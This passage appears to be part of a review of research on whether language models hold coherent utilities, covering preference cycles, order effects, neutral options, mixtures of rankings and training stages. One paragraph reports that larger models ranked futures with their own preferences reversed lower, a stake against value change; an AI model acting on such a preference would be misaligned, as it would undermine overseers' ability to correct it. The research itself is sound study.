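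By this measure, coherence increased with capability. The fitted scale predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models, and larger models chose more decisively. In the largest models, preference cycles fell below 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to rescue from a burning museum, the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

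A model with only coarse preferences could produce a similarly low cycle figure. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five equal tiers, always prefers a higher tier, and chooses at random within a tier. A cycle needs three outcomes from the same tier, which happens in about 4% of triples, and a quarter of those form a cycle, so about 1% of all triples are cycles. A fitted scale would predict this model's choices 90% of the time, because only one random pair in five falls within a tier.

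*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, with separate sets of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. Held-out accuracy averaged 94.4%, and the lowest was 88.9%. A model that only sorted outcomes into nine tiers would score about the same as the average on random pairs. The basic result therefore replicates and extends beyond comparisons like the one between the kayak and the asteroid, but the paper also reports a gap between these fitted preferences and the models' behaviour.

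Mazeika and colleagues also measured how models ranked futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models ranked severe reversals lower, which would be a bad sign for corrigibility if they acted on those rankings. The researchers say the results don't indicate that current models actively resist such changes. A model's choice between two sentences about the future is weak evidence of what it would do when someone tries to retrain it.

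### When the answer is always "A"

Like human annotators and model judges, these models are sometimes influenced by which option comes first. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled A. When the amount was $10,000 it picked the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it picked the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking A as a sign of indifference. They average the answers from the two orders, so that these cases count as an even split, and the fitted scale then predicts choices much better.

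The car example supports them, because the order effect appears only when the options are close in value. The better fit is weaker evidence, because the scale has no term for position, so averaging would improve the fit whether "A" expressed indifference or hid a weak preference. Averaging also shrinks a real margin, as with the randomized sides described earlier. If a model's true margin in favour of the car is 1 and being option A adds 5, the model picks the car 51% of the time on average, instead of 73%.

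Sensitivity to order and framing varies by model. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between simple gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning were nearly unaffected by the order of the gambles, or by whether the question described gains or losses. Conversational models were strongly affected by both.

Other wording changes have had mixed effects. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors and relabelled the options, and each model's utilities (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) stayed highly correlated across versions. A coarse ranking would be enough to produce such correlations. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that survey answers from five leading models were much less stable. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number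 instead of words, often shifted answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

Khan and colleagues also retested the most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on two scales. With a four-point scale that forced a preference, it again ranked some countries above others. With a fifth, neutral option, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

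This is good evidence against treating the exchange rate as a settled judgement about whose life matters more. It doesn't show that the forced choices were random, since the hierarchy returned without the neutral option. GPT-4o may have both a slight preference for some lives over others and a trained habit of declaring all lives equal. The forced choice would then show the preference, and the scale with a neutral option would show the habit. Developers would care about both, because an agent that has to allocate something scarce may not have a neutral option.

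Models often choose a neutral option when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their values and offered "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. The models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In tests of social bias, however, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option rarely moved a model's preferences by more than 5 percentage points. When the models didn't choose the neutral option, their answers closely resembled those they gave when forced to choose. Forced choice therefore makes models appear to have more opinions than they do, but the preferences that remain when a neutral option is available aren't necessarily a product of the format.

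### One noisy ranking or several

A more basic objection is that a good fit doesn't prove there is only one underlying ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven open models compared items within sets of 50, using four wordings and both orders. Each set contained one kind of item: jokes, American cities by population, isotopes by half-life, or people whom a runaway car might hit.

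They tested for strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Bradley-Terry always satisfies this condition. The models violated it more than chance would explain in nearly every case, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

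Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the choices, and they include the scale from *Utility Engineering* in that criticism. But their condition assumes that every item has the same kind of noise, whereas *Utility Engineering* lets the spread vary from item to item. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5, then A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 92% of the time, and A beats C only 74% of the time. This violates the condition even though there is one underlying ranking. The athlete example is harder to dismiss, because the *Utility Engineering* formula can't produce a cycle of majority choices. Under that formula, an outcome with a higher mean always beats one with a lower mean more than half the time.

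Their alternative is a mixture of several consistent rankings, where each answer draws on one of them. Three annotators with sensible preferences produced a cycle in the same way in the Borda count section. The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. On the dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.57 for human participants and 4.89 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The last figure is close to the method's maximum of five, at which the method was less reliable in tests on artificial data.

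These rankings could reflect groups of annotators whose values differ, but confusion about facts can produce the same pattern. Chawla and colleagues suggest that both pretraining text and feedback from many people could lead to multiple rankings, but they didn't trace any ranking to either. Several models also needed multiple rankings for city populations, which have nothing to do with values. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in another.

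These findings are compatible with *Utility Engineering*, which found that cycles were rare. Items of the same kind produce more close comparisons than items as different as kayaks and asteroids, and the largest models in *Utility Engineering* were much bigger than the seven tested here. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found very few cycles, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000. But the models it tested violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option shouldn't change the relative appeal of the first two. Thornley's argument about the shutdown button assumes that preferences don't depend on the other options available, so transitive choices alone wouldn't be enough for it to apply.

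Numerical judgments are harder to reconcile than choices. If a model judges that someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also judge that the person would accept the second item plus $20 in exchange for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested such relationships and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. These were estimates of a person's preferences rather than statements of the models' own, but a system that acts for a user would rely on such estimates.

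### Before and after preference training

The most direct test would be to fit a utility scale to the same model immediately before and after preference training, using a broad set of outcomes. No published study seems to have done this. *Utility Engineering* used only chat models, so its trend with capability can't separate the effects of preference training from those of pretraining. Its researchers suspect that larger models' utilities resemble one another because the models share pretraining data.

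Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) compared base models with their chat versions in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. They gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choices between gambles that psychologists had designed to elicit cyclic preferences in people. In 600 statistical tests, they found substantial evidence against transitivity only 11 times, always in a chat or instruct version.

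The test can't distinguish coherence from having no preferences, so this result doesn't show that chat training damages coherence. A base model that always picks the first gamble, or picks at random, ends up with an even split on every pair once the researchers combine the two orders, and even splits violate neither of Song and colleagues' definitions of transitivity. A model can violate those definitions only if it favours some gambles over others. Chat training also combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

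Ge and colleagues could separate the training stages because OLMo 3 has a public copy from each one. They fitted a four-parameter model of risky choice to each copy. The table gives the correlation between the fitted model's predictions and the actual choices after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after the final reinforcement learning.

| OLMo 3 version | Gambles with stated odds | Gambles shown as past payoffs |
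|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 0.80 → 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.35 → 0.37 → 0.44 |
| 7B Think | 1.00 → 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.61 → 0.96 → 1.00 |
| 32B Think | 1.00 → 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.99 → 0.93 |

They report no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning, and five of the six sequences in the table support that. The exception is the 7B Think model, whose choices from past payoffs became far more predictable after DPO. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, and no gamble appeared in more than one pair, so it couldn't reveal cycles. It also had no base model for comparison.

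Other results suggest that training strengthens patterns that already exist. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values in models' short answers with those in their longer arguments. The two matched poorly, but better after alignment training, which for most of the models meant DPO. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the base model already had the mechanism for agreeing with a user's stated opinion. After post-training, the mechanism's ten strongest components had more than twice the effect.

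*Utility Engineering* compares a model before and after training on conflicting votes. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play six American citizens for each question, then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model to match the share of votes for each option. The Llama model's agreement with the majority on unseen questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of its answers to open-ended questions that matched its own highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. It therefore learned the citizens' preferences without becoming more likely to act on a single ranking. However, this was supervised fine-tuning on simulated votes, not reinforcement learning on human labels.
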